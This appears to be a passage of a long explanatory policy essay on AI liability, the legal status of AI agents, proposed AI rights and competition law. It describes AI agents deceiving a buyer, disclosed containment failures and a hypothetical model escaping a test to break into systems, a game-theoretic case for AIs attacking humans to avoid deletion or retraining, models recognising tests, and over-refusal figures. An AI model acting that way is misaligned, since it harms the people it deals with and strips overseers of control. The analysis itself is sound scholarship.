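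The firm's wealth is fairly easy to establish, but the chance of disaster is not. Weil suggests testing whether the model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the results gives a minimum estimate of the risk, because the tests will miss some possibilities. Experts could still disagree widely. If one puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award would be $800 million under the first estimate and $8 million under the second.

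Weil replies that any safety policy relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. This is a fair answer, but the advantage is limited because, as he also says, the jury must judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have at the time of the release. People find it hard to ignore an outcome they already know, and a jury that has just heard about a frightening accident may think the danger was obvious. A legislature could reduce the guesswork by listing the kinds of near miss that count, such as a model that deceives its operators and injures someone, and setting a range of damages for each.

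Current law is a bigger obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, so a careful company would not owe them. A legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, $800 million would be 80 times the compensation. An earlier case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more favourable to Weil. The court upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. Even so, a company would appeal an award based mostly on a catastrophe that never happened.

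### Insurance, a duty of care or a safe harbour

Weil also wants the law to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release the model. The developer would have to pay before any accident, which matters if its managers are reckless or don't believe in the danger. An insurer might charge Alder less for installing better filters, and the insurer could lose its own money if it misjudged them.

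The objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers have almost no experience of AI catastrophes to base prices on. They may charge far too much or refuse to sell cover at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. If nobody sells the compulsory policy, the rule becomes a ban on new models. An insurer that does sell it can lose only up to the policy's limit, so it has no more reason than Alder to worry about larger losses. The rule would also favour companies rich enough to cover the risk themselves, which would make the market more concentrated.

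A statutory duty of care is simpler. It would require frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms, whoever the victim is. If the statute also let victims sue, the hospital and the family would not have to argue that Alder owed them a duty. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have created such a duty for catastrophic harm, enforced by the state attorney general. The draft under negotiation in the US Senate reportedly includes a similar duty.

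Critics of a duty of care say nobody knows what "reasonable" means in a field with few settled practices, so developers would find out only when a court punished one of them. But common standards would emerge over time, and the disclosures that California and New York require would help courts compare companies. Weil's complaint still applies, because a company that matched its competitors' precautions would usually owe nothing.

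Dean Ball proposed the opposite approach in 2025, before he joined OpenAI. Under his plan, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that earned a certificate would be protected from legal claims over customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. If a swindler cheats thousands of people by telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company.

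The comparison is only partly convincing. A telephone company doesn't normally listen to its customers' calls, whereas OpenAI's staff had already banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter for what the shooter typed. The plan also takes away the hospital's claim. If Alder has a certificate and the criminal has no money, the hospital and the family bear the whole loss. Ball has suggested that the protection could end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. The hospital's $30 million loss would be far below that level.

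Ball would still hold developers liable when they lose control of a model, so a company whose model escaped from a test and broke into other firms' systems would have no protection. His plan could also raise standards among developers that would otherwise do very little, because they would value the safe harbour highly. But a developer could shop for the most lenient certifier, as companies can when they choose their own auditors. It would be better to treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could try to rebut. That would still reward careful companies while leaving the hospital a chance of being paid.

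### New liability laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union has changed its law the most. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, as a product. Developers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of personal data. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

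In the hospital case, the patient's family could sue under the directive, but the hospital could not, because only individuals can claim. Alder could not reduce what it owes the family by blaming the criminal if a defect in the model also contributed to the death. The family would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Even then, Alder might escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often don't understand why a model behaves as it does.

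The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's failure to follow a safety rule had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims, the hospital's best chance of recovering its losses in Europe, therefore still depend on each country's law.

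Of two 2025 bills in the US Congress, one would make it easier to sue AI developers and the other would make it harder. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That would settle whether a model is a product, though victims would still have to prove causation. The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. It would not protect Alder in the hospital case, because the criminal was not a professional advising a client.

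State governments can also sue. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn users of its dangers. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes the case as the first such lawsuit by a state against the company. A state can afford a long case and has less reason than a grieving family to accept a confidential settlement.

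### Harms too large for anyone to pay for

If a disaster costs more than the developer that caused it can pay, the law could make its competitors pay the rest. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) sets out a plan in which each frontier company's share would be proportional to how risky it is. In the example of a $100 billion disaster, the firm that caused it would pay $20 billion and the others would share the remaining $80 billion. Each company would then have a reason to watch its competitors and press for strict standards.

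The difficulty is measuring risk. The plan suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue, similar to the one used to set American banks' deposit insurance payments. Those factors mostly reflect a company's size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one and could do little to reduce its share except shrink. A formula based on outside safety assessments would be fairer, if the assessments were good enough.

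Nuclear power offers a different model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and it caps what they owe beyond that. A similar law for AI would ensure that victims received some money quickly. Weil opposes it because a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He argues that regulators can make up for the missing incentive with reactors because they know how to make them safe, but that nobody can write rules that would guarantee the safety of a much more capable AI system. A government fund could instead pay victims first and then recover as much as possible from the developer, with no cap on what the developer owes.

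Liability is also a poor remedy for harm spread thinly across many people. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that AI companies don't pay for diffuse damage to society. If false stories written by AI make millions of voters slightly worse informed, no single voter has lost enough to sue. Long chains of events cause a similar problem. If one company publishes a model's weights and a rival responds by rushing out an unsafe product, the rival's victims can't realistically sue the first company.

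Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could still leave no working courts. Punitive damages for near misses are the only part of tort law that could influence a developer's decisions about such risks, and they work only if near misses happen before the disaster. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

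## How should the law treat AI systems that act on their own?

The criminal in the hospital attack used a model to cause harm deliberately, but an AI agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures in the weeks before August 24, 2026. A person who broke into another company's computers could go to prison, but American computer crime law mainly punishes intentional access without permission, and when an agent breaks in, there may be no person who intended it.

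Much of the law depends on what a person intended, knew or had authority to do. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own property, stand trial or pay damages.

### One dishonest sale

Suppose Dana, who sells used vehicles, has an AI agent built on a model developed by a company called Alder. She gives the agent access to her files and email and tells it to sell a van by the end of the month. The files show that the van was in a serious crash, but the agent writes to a buyer, Sam, that it has never had an accident. Sam pays $20,000 for a van worth $12,000. Dana did not ask the agent to lie, and Alder trained its model to be honest.

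Criminal law is little help here because fraud generally requires someone who knew that a statement was false and meant to deceive. Dana never saw the message, Alder's staff have never heard of the van, and prosecutors can't charge the agent. If Dana had told the agent to lie, she would be as guilty as if she had written the message herself. She might also be guilty if she had seen it lie to earlier buyers and let it continue.

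Contract law helps Sam more. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A buyer can usually cancel a contract that rests on an important false statement, even an innocent one, so Sam can probably return the van and demand his money back. But he has no contract with Alder, and if Dana is bankrupt he may recover very little. The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions, for example by buying ten more vans. The federal statute on electronic signatures upholds contracts made by software only if the software's actions are "legally attributable" to the person they would bind, and it doesn't define when they are.

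Agency law, which governs people who act for others, would fill most of these gaps if the agent were human. An employer is normally liable for a salesperson's lies about the goods, even if the employer had forbidden lying. But under the standard American definition, agency is a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Sam would therefore have to persuade a court to extend the rule to software, or prove that Dana was careless.

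| | If a human employee lied to Sam | If the AI agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Prosecutors could charge the employee | Probably nobody to charge |
| Contract law | Sam could cancel the sale | Probably the same |
| Agency law | Dana would normally owe damages | Unsettled |

### Holding the user or developer responsible

The simplest answer is to treat the agent's acts as Dana's, since she chose to use it and keeps the profit. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, Sam would still have to prove the rest of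 his case.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) shows where the comparison between AI agents and employees fails. A human agent must tell its principal (the person it acts for) important facts that it knows or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". Instructions are also incomplete. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. Agency law expects an agent to interpret such an order reasonably and sometimes to ask what the principal wants. Developers could train agents to be less certain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often, but users would save no time if agents asked about everything.

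Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. An AI agent might instead favour the company that built it, and if Sam had used an agent too, Alder's model might have been acting for both sides. But greater loyalty to Dana would not have helped Sam, who needed protection from an agent that put Dana's sale first. Kolt therefore argues that agents should also serve wider interests than their users'.

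Employers control staff through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Dana can't read thousands of messages before they go out. She can't retrain the model either, though Alder can. Kolt leaves open how to divide liability among the companies involved. A fair rule would let Sam recover damages from Dana, and let Dana recover them from Alder if she had used the agent as intended and the agent lied anyway.

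*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that these proposals rely heavily on the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain, and leave out civil law and other traditions.

### Identifying agents and keeping records

Holding Dana responsible works only if Sam can find her. With an agent identifier, he could see that he is dealing with software and who is responsible for it. Kolt also describes proposals to monitor agents in real time, log what they do, and register them much as governments register businesses. In the van case, a log could show that the agent had opened the crash record and that Dana's instructions didn't mention lying. Without a log, Dana could blame the model while Alder blamed her instructions.

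Some laws and standards now include parts of this. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the act will also require those systems to record events automatically. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a voluntary standard from September 2025, uses cryptographically signed records to prove what a user authorised an agent to buy. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them and control their access to other systems.

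Criminals won't register their agents, so identifiers work best if banks and online marketplaces refuse to deal with agents that lack them. Logs contain a lot about the user's life. A sensible law would require identifiers and logs for agents that spend money or sign contracts, and would keep the logs private unless a court orders their release in a dispute.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

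O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would try to prevent the lie by placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts, even when a user orders them. An agent would then have legal duties without being a legal person. The law already does the reverse with babies, who have rights but hardly any duties. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares the idea with Spain's "entities without legal personality", such as an undivided inheritance, which can owe tax although it isn't a person.

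Applying a duty not to commit fraud to an AI agent requires some substitute for human intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information it was given, including the crash record. The court could also examine the agent's written reasoning, though this may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Alternatively, a legislature could write offences for AI that depend on whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm, regardless of the AI's state of mind.

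Requiring AI agents to obey every law would be too burdensome, so O'Keefe and colleagues would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They leave the exact list open and write mainly about the United States. They prefer law to values chosen by AI companies because, in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. That argument doesn't apply to a dictatorship. If criticising the president is a crime, a law-following agent would refuse to help a dissident write a leaflet. An international version of the requirement should therefore cover only serious offences that most democracies recognise, such as fraud and computer intrusion.

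The law is also often unclear. If Dana's van stalls on cold mornings, saying it "runs beautifully" might be ordinary sales talk or a misrepresentation. An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then act on a bizarre conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. This method fails for rules that courts rarely consider, including many that bind the executive branch. In hard cases, an agent could consult a human lawyer.

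A regulator could require AI systems to reach a minimum score on a compliance test before release. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark on which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since, but an agent can know fraud law perfectly and still lie to a buyer. A better test would give the agent a sales task in which lying would help it sell, and count its lies. The test should be disguised, because models often recognise when they are being tested. Testers should also count needless refusals. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly refused 85 to 99% of improper requests, depending on the test, but complied with only 71 to 85% of proper ones.

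O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring such tests for government agents, partly because officials are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure how far to go with private agents. A mild rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign. This would help Sam, but he would have to discover the lie himself.

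The strongest objection to making AI agents obey the law is that if millions of them obey it exactly, whoever writes or interprets it can change what they all do at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge could do this, and suggest sending disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. That doesn't help if the legislature is misusing this power. They also leave open whether AI agents working for the government could refuse to follow the president's interpretation of a statute, which matters for whether AI would help with a coup. And they accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. LawAI describes an "expansive effort" already under way by the US government to dictate AI models' values through executive orders, procurement rules and other means.

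O'Keefe has since conceded in LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that law-following AI also can't prevent the use of loopholes, because using them is legal.

### Giving AI systems limited rights

A duty to obey the law assumes that developers can make AI agents obey. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what to do if developers can't. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let very capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, much as companies can. They propose this to protect humans, not for the AI's own welfare.

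They imagine AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Today the developer owns such a system and may delete or retrain it, which would prevent it from achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein call this a human "attack", and an AI attack would aim to disempower people permanently. These are their illustrative payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
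|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000; AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0; AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won a war.

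Salib and Goldstein propose a long series of small deals between humans and AIs that courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Peace is therefore the better choice for both sides as long as they expect to keep trading.

The argument is weakest on that last condition. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the possibility that people and AI systems may value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But with their payoffs, if each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300 (3 ÷ 0.01). For the total to exceed 5,000, the loss per deal has to be below 0.06%. A small chance after each deal that trade will end has the same effect, so an AI that expects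 its developer to replace it next year has little reason to be patient. Larger deals would make peace easier to sustain.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which is why a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour hires an accountant even if she could do her own taxes faster. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for better uses. If it were short of energy, though, people would compete with it for that energy, and it would gain by letting them starve. Even when trade benefits both sides, people might not earn enough to live on.

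Rights don't remove the danger of mutual distrust either, because attacking first is still rational if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it could win with almost no losses, and that wealth might help a weaker one become dangerous. They would withdraw an AI's rights if it used its resources to increase its ability to harm people, but by then it might be too late to enforce the withdrawal. The proposal is worth studying for future systems, but it doesn't justify giving today's agents bank accounts.

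### State laws against AI personhood

At least three states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants and several other things.

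The best argument for such laws is that personhood could shield the people responsible. If Dana's agent could own property, she might make it the official seller of the van and leave $500 in its account, so Sam would win his lawsuit but collect only that $500. The law could prevent this by keeping users and developers fully liable even if AI systems had rights. O'Keefe and colleagues say the duties they propose for agents would supplement the responsibilities of developers and users.

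A ban on AI personhood doesn't settle who pays for harm. Alder could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's lie. A paper summarised by LawAI argues that developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over models they can interpret and predict, so courts should make it easier for victims to prove that harm was foreseeable. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would generally make the AI system's owner or user responsible.

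The Ohio bill would also bar AI from owning property or running a company. The older bans don't mention companies, which may leave a way around them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some states' laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, put software in charge and then leave the company. The software would then control a legal person without being one itself. States could prevent this by requiring every company to have at least one human manager who is legally responsible for what its software does.

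## Can competition law keep a few firms from controlling advanced AI?

Liability rules only determine who pays when an AI system hurts someone. If a company's system works perfectly but has no serious rival, the relevant law is competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It bars rivals from agreeing not to compete, bars dominant firms from protecting their position by unfair means, and lets governments block mergers that would substantially weaken competition. It does not forbid a company from being large, so a developer that wins almost every customer by offering a better model does not violate it.

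### Who controls chips, computing, models and applications

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs an OpenAI model in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

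Chips are the most concentrated layer, because Nvidia and TSMC each have most of their market. Google and Amazon offer some competition with their own AI chips, which Anthropic uses on a large scale. In cloud computing, Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The application layer has thousands of firms, but many depend on a model from a company that also sells a competing application.

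The big companies also own parts of one another. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's reorganised business in October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

Amazon funds Anthropic, supplies its computing power, sells its models and makes models that compete with them. Amazon also reportedly found the way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. It may have had only safety in mind, but a company with so many roles will often have mixed motives.

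### Why the industry concentrates, and what works against it

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, which favours the developer with the most customers. A developer that spends $500 million on a model can recover the cost by charging 100 million customers $5 each, while one with five million customers would need to charge $100. The bigger developer can charge less or spend the difference on its next model. It also learns more from how people use its products, and can use its best model to help build the next one. Customers are slow to leave, because a business that has built its systems around one cloud company's tools may need months to move.

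Falling prices work against concentration. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a business $1 million a year now would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. But the estimate covers only the cost of using a model to reach a fixed level of ability, and the cost of training the best model has generally gone up.

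Market shares have also moved quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek's cheap model surprised the big American companies. So an early lead doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep its customers. But the lead in the most capable models has mostly passed among a few companies with access to computing power that few newcomers can match.

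A buyer's choice of suppliers therefore depends on how capable a model it needs. A hospital that wants a chatbot to book appointments has dozens of cheap options, but a bank that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs the best model currently available and may have only three suppliers.

### What a merger test catches and what it misses

Regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, and the two smallest want to merge:

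before: 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

after: 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400

The US merger guidelines date from 2023, and the Trump administration kept them when it took office. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. This merger adds 400 points, well over the threshold, so it would be presumed illegal. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that neither can afford to train a frontier model alone. That argument is worth considering in AI, because two weak developers may restrain the leader less than one strong developer would.

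The index works badly when sales are a poor guide to capability. Of the three invented companies in earlier examples, Alder had $30 billion in revenue over three years, Birch had $400 million, and the research laboratory Cedar had only $10 million, though all three had equally capable models. If they were the whole market and Alder bought Cedar, the index would rise by less than 7 points, even though one of the three independent developers would disappear. Regulators can still object to the purchase of a potential rival, but they can't rely on the presumption.

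The index also doesn't measure ties between layers, such as the stakes that the three largest cloud companies hold in the developers that depend on them. Those three contribute only about 1,400 points to the index for the cloud market, and the many smaller firms add little, so the total is below the 1,800 threshold.

Some deals are not structured as mergers. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, without buying a share of the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has shown how merger law can cover such deals. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the AI company Inflection's staff in 2024 as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

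### Partnerships and exclusive deals

Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC says these had involved more than $20 billion of investment by January 2025. The staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes how the cloud companies gained rights to be consulted, some control and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) summarises one worry, that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing and engineers.

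The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, supported only part of the report. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) emphasised what AI could do for innovation and growth. The partnerships have become less exclusive since then, as Microsoft's investment in Anthropic shows. But a developer funded by every large cloud company may be no more independent than one that depends on a single investor.

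Britain has found it hard to fit these deals into merger law. In 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. But it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's or Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers. It reached the same decision on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not since taken control of it.

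The CMA can now also write conduct rules for companies it designates as having "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in search in October 2025. A CMA inquiry had already recommended considering the same status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, where each had 30 to 40% of British spending.

Exclusive deals are easier to limit than ownership, and the US case against Google shows how such limits work. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. His September 2025 remedy bars Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app. Google may still pay for placement, but a phone maker that takes its money must be free to offer a rival assistant too. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data, which matters to AI companies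 whose products search the web.

The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing. The government filed its own appeal in February.

The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its AI investments but dropped the request in March 2025. Anthropic had objected that losing Google's money would help its larger competitors. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but its argument is sound. Banning such investments outright would remove one of the few sources of money large enough to fund a challenger. It would be better to ban the terms that harm competition, such as a promise to use only one cloud company or a veto over a developer's other suppliers. Regulators should also require companies to report large investments in frontier developers, whatever legal form the deals take.

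### Separation, equal access and public computing

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that court cases will be enough. The US government sued Google in October 2020 and waited almost five years for a remedy, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply rules in advance, as governments have long done with railways, telephone networks and electricity companies.

The strictest tool is structural separation, which bars a company in one layer of an industry from owning businesses in another. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so they couldn't favour their own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from developing AI models. It would remove Google's incentive to give its own developers the best chips and make outsiders wait. But Google's chips are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's,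 and Google built them partly because it had its own AI to run. Separation could therefore increase competition in models but reduce it in chips.

Equal-access duties require a company to serve competitors on the same terms as its own business, without changing who owns it. Windsurf's case shows why they are needed. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the company's direct access to Claude with little warning. A small company can hardly plan a product if its supplier may withdraw the AI model it depends on for competitive reasons.

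However, a strict duty to give every customer equal access would conflict with safety. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Under such a duty, it would have had to give the model to everyone or to no one. The duty should therefore let developers refuse or delay access for published security reasons that also apply to their own commercial products. A regulator would need to check those reasons, since a developer could easily call a competitor a security risk.

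Public options would add a supplier rather than restrict existing ones. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that publicly provided computing would increase competition and guarantee basic access. They also suggest user-owned cooperatives.

Public computing is far less powerful than the systems used to develop the most advanced AI. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the machine would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing else. It is much better suited to university research and safety testing than to competing with OpenAI. The European Union plans "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would come much closer to the computing power of leading AI companies. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute,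 and its report is due by January 1, 2027.

A government that owns computing power also chooses who uses it. Independent scientists should allocate computing time under published rules, because otherwise officials could give it to their friends as a favour.

### The case for no new antitrust policy

*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from the think tank ITIF, reviews 28 concerns about AI. It says two of them, that firms with key inputs will control the market and that technology monopolies will grow stronger, need no new policy, and it leaves them to existing law and markets. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the industry group ACT | The App Association, similarly argues that authorities should apply existing laws to actual harms. It warns that Europe's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for large online platforms, is already discouraging innovation.

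Falling prices and changing market shares are good evidence for this view. Rules designed around OpenAI's dominance in 2023 would have targeted the wrong company two years later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* raises a separate concern, that break-ups, interoperability mandates and compulsory data sharing may have unintended consequences for national security, since a few private companies now drive the research.

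But the evidence comes mostly from the model layer. Nvidia has dominated AI chips for years, and customers can't switch cloud companies as easily as they switch chatbots. Existing law is also slow, and a startup that loses access to a model can't wait five years for a judgment. The sensible compromise is to leave prices and products at the model layer alone and regulate chips and cloud computing with a few rules, because the leading companies there have changed much less.

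### Open-weight models as a counterweight

Open-weight models give customers an alternative. If Alder doubles its prices, a business can run a free model on rented computers instead, and the threat of losing customers restrains Alder even if few of them leave. The threat is fairly strong because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found that their lag in hacking ability had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

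Many of the best open models are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of these models through American business, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

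A Chinese model that runs on a company's own servers does not have to send any data to China, but it could contain a hidden flaw that nobody finds. That risk is a good reason to keep the model out of a power station, but only a weak reason to keep it out of a holiday-rental website. A broad ban would also remove the cheapest competition that American developers face. The chairs also recommended building up American open models, and without this a ban would mostly help incumbents.

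Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can solve the problem. Anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips and usually cloud services, so the companies that supply them keep their power. The company that publishes the weights can also keep its next model closed.

The safety risk is harder to deal with, because nobody can withdraw published weights. For most models this risk is small, and the competition is worth having. But if a model would help a novice make a pathogen, no plausible saving for businesses would justify publishing its weights. The narrow approval rule suggested earlier would do little harm to competition, because it would apply only to weights with a specific and severely dangerous ability.

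### Would more rivals make AI less safe?

If competition law succeeded and more companies trained frontier models, developers might become less careful as they raced each other. Suppose each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a severe accident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^*n* for *n* developers, which is 3.0% with three developers and 5.9% with six. Doubling the number of developers almost doubles the risk unless each developer cuts its own chance of an accident by about half, and pressure to release first tends to raise that chance.

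But concentration has its own dangers. If every hospital uses the same model, one hidden fault affects all of them at once. Competing firms can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The European Union's top competition official has said that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The objection is a good reason to choose remedies carefully. Offering cheap public computing to anyone who wants to train a frontier model would add competitors to the race. Equal access to cloud computing and existing models would mostly help companies that build applications rather than new frontier models. Safety rules that bind every developer also make competition less dangerous, because a company can't win customers by skipping a test the law requires.

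### What developers may agree on now

The other safety objection is that competition law stops developers from cooperating. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the justification. An agreement to pause AI development looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares several designs:

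| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause after a bad test result | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
| Developers promise one another to pause | High; a court may not consider their reasons |

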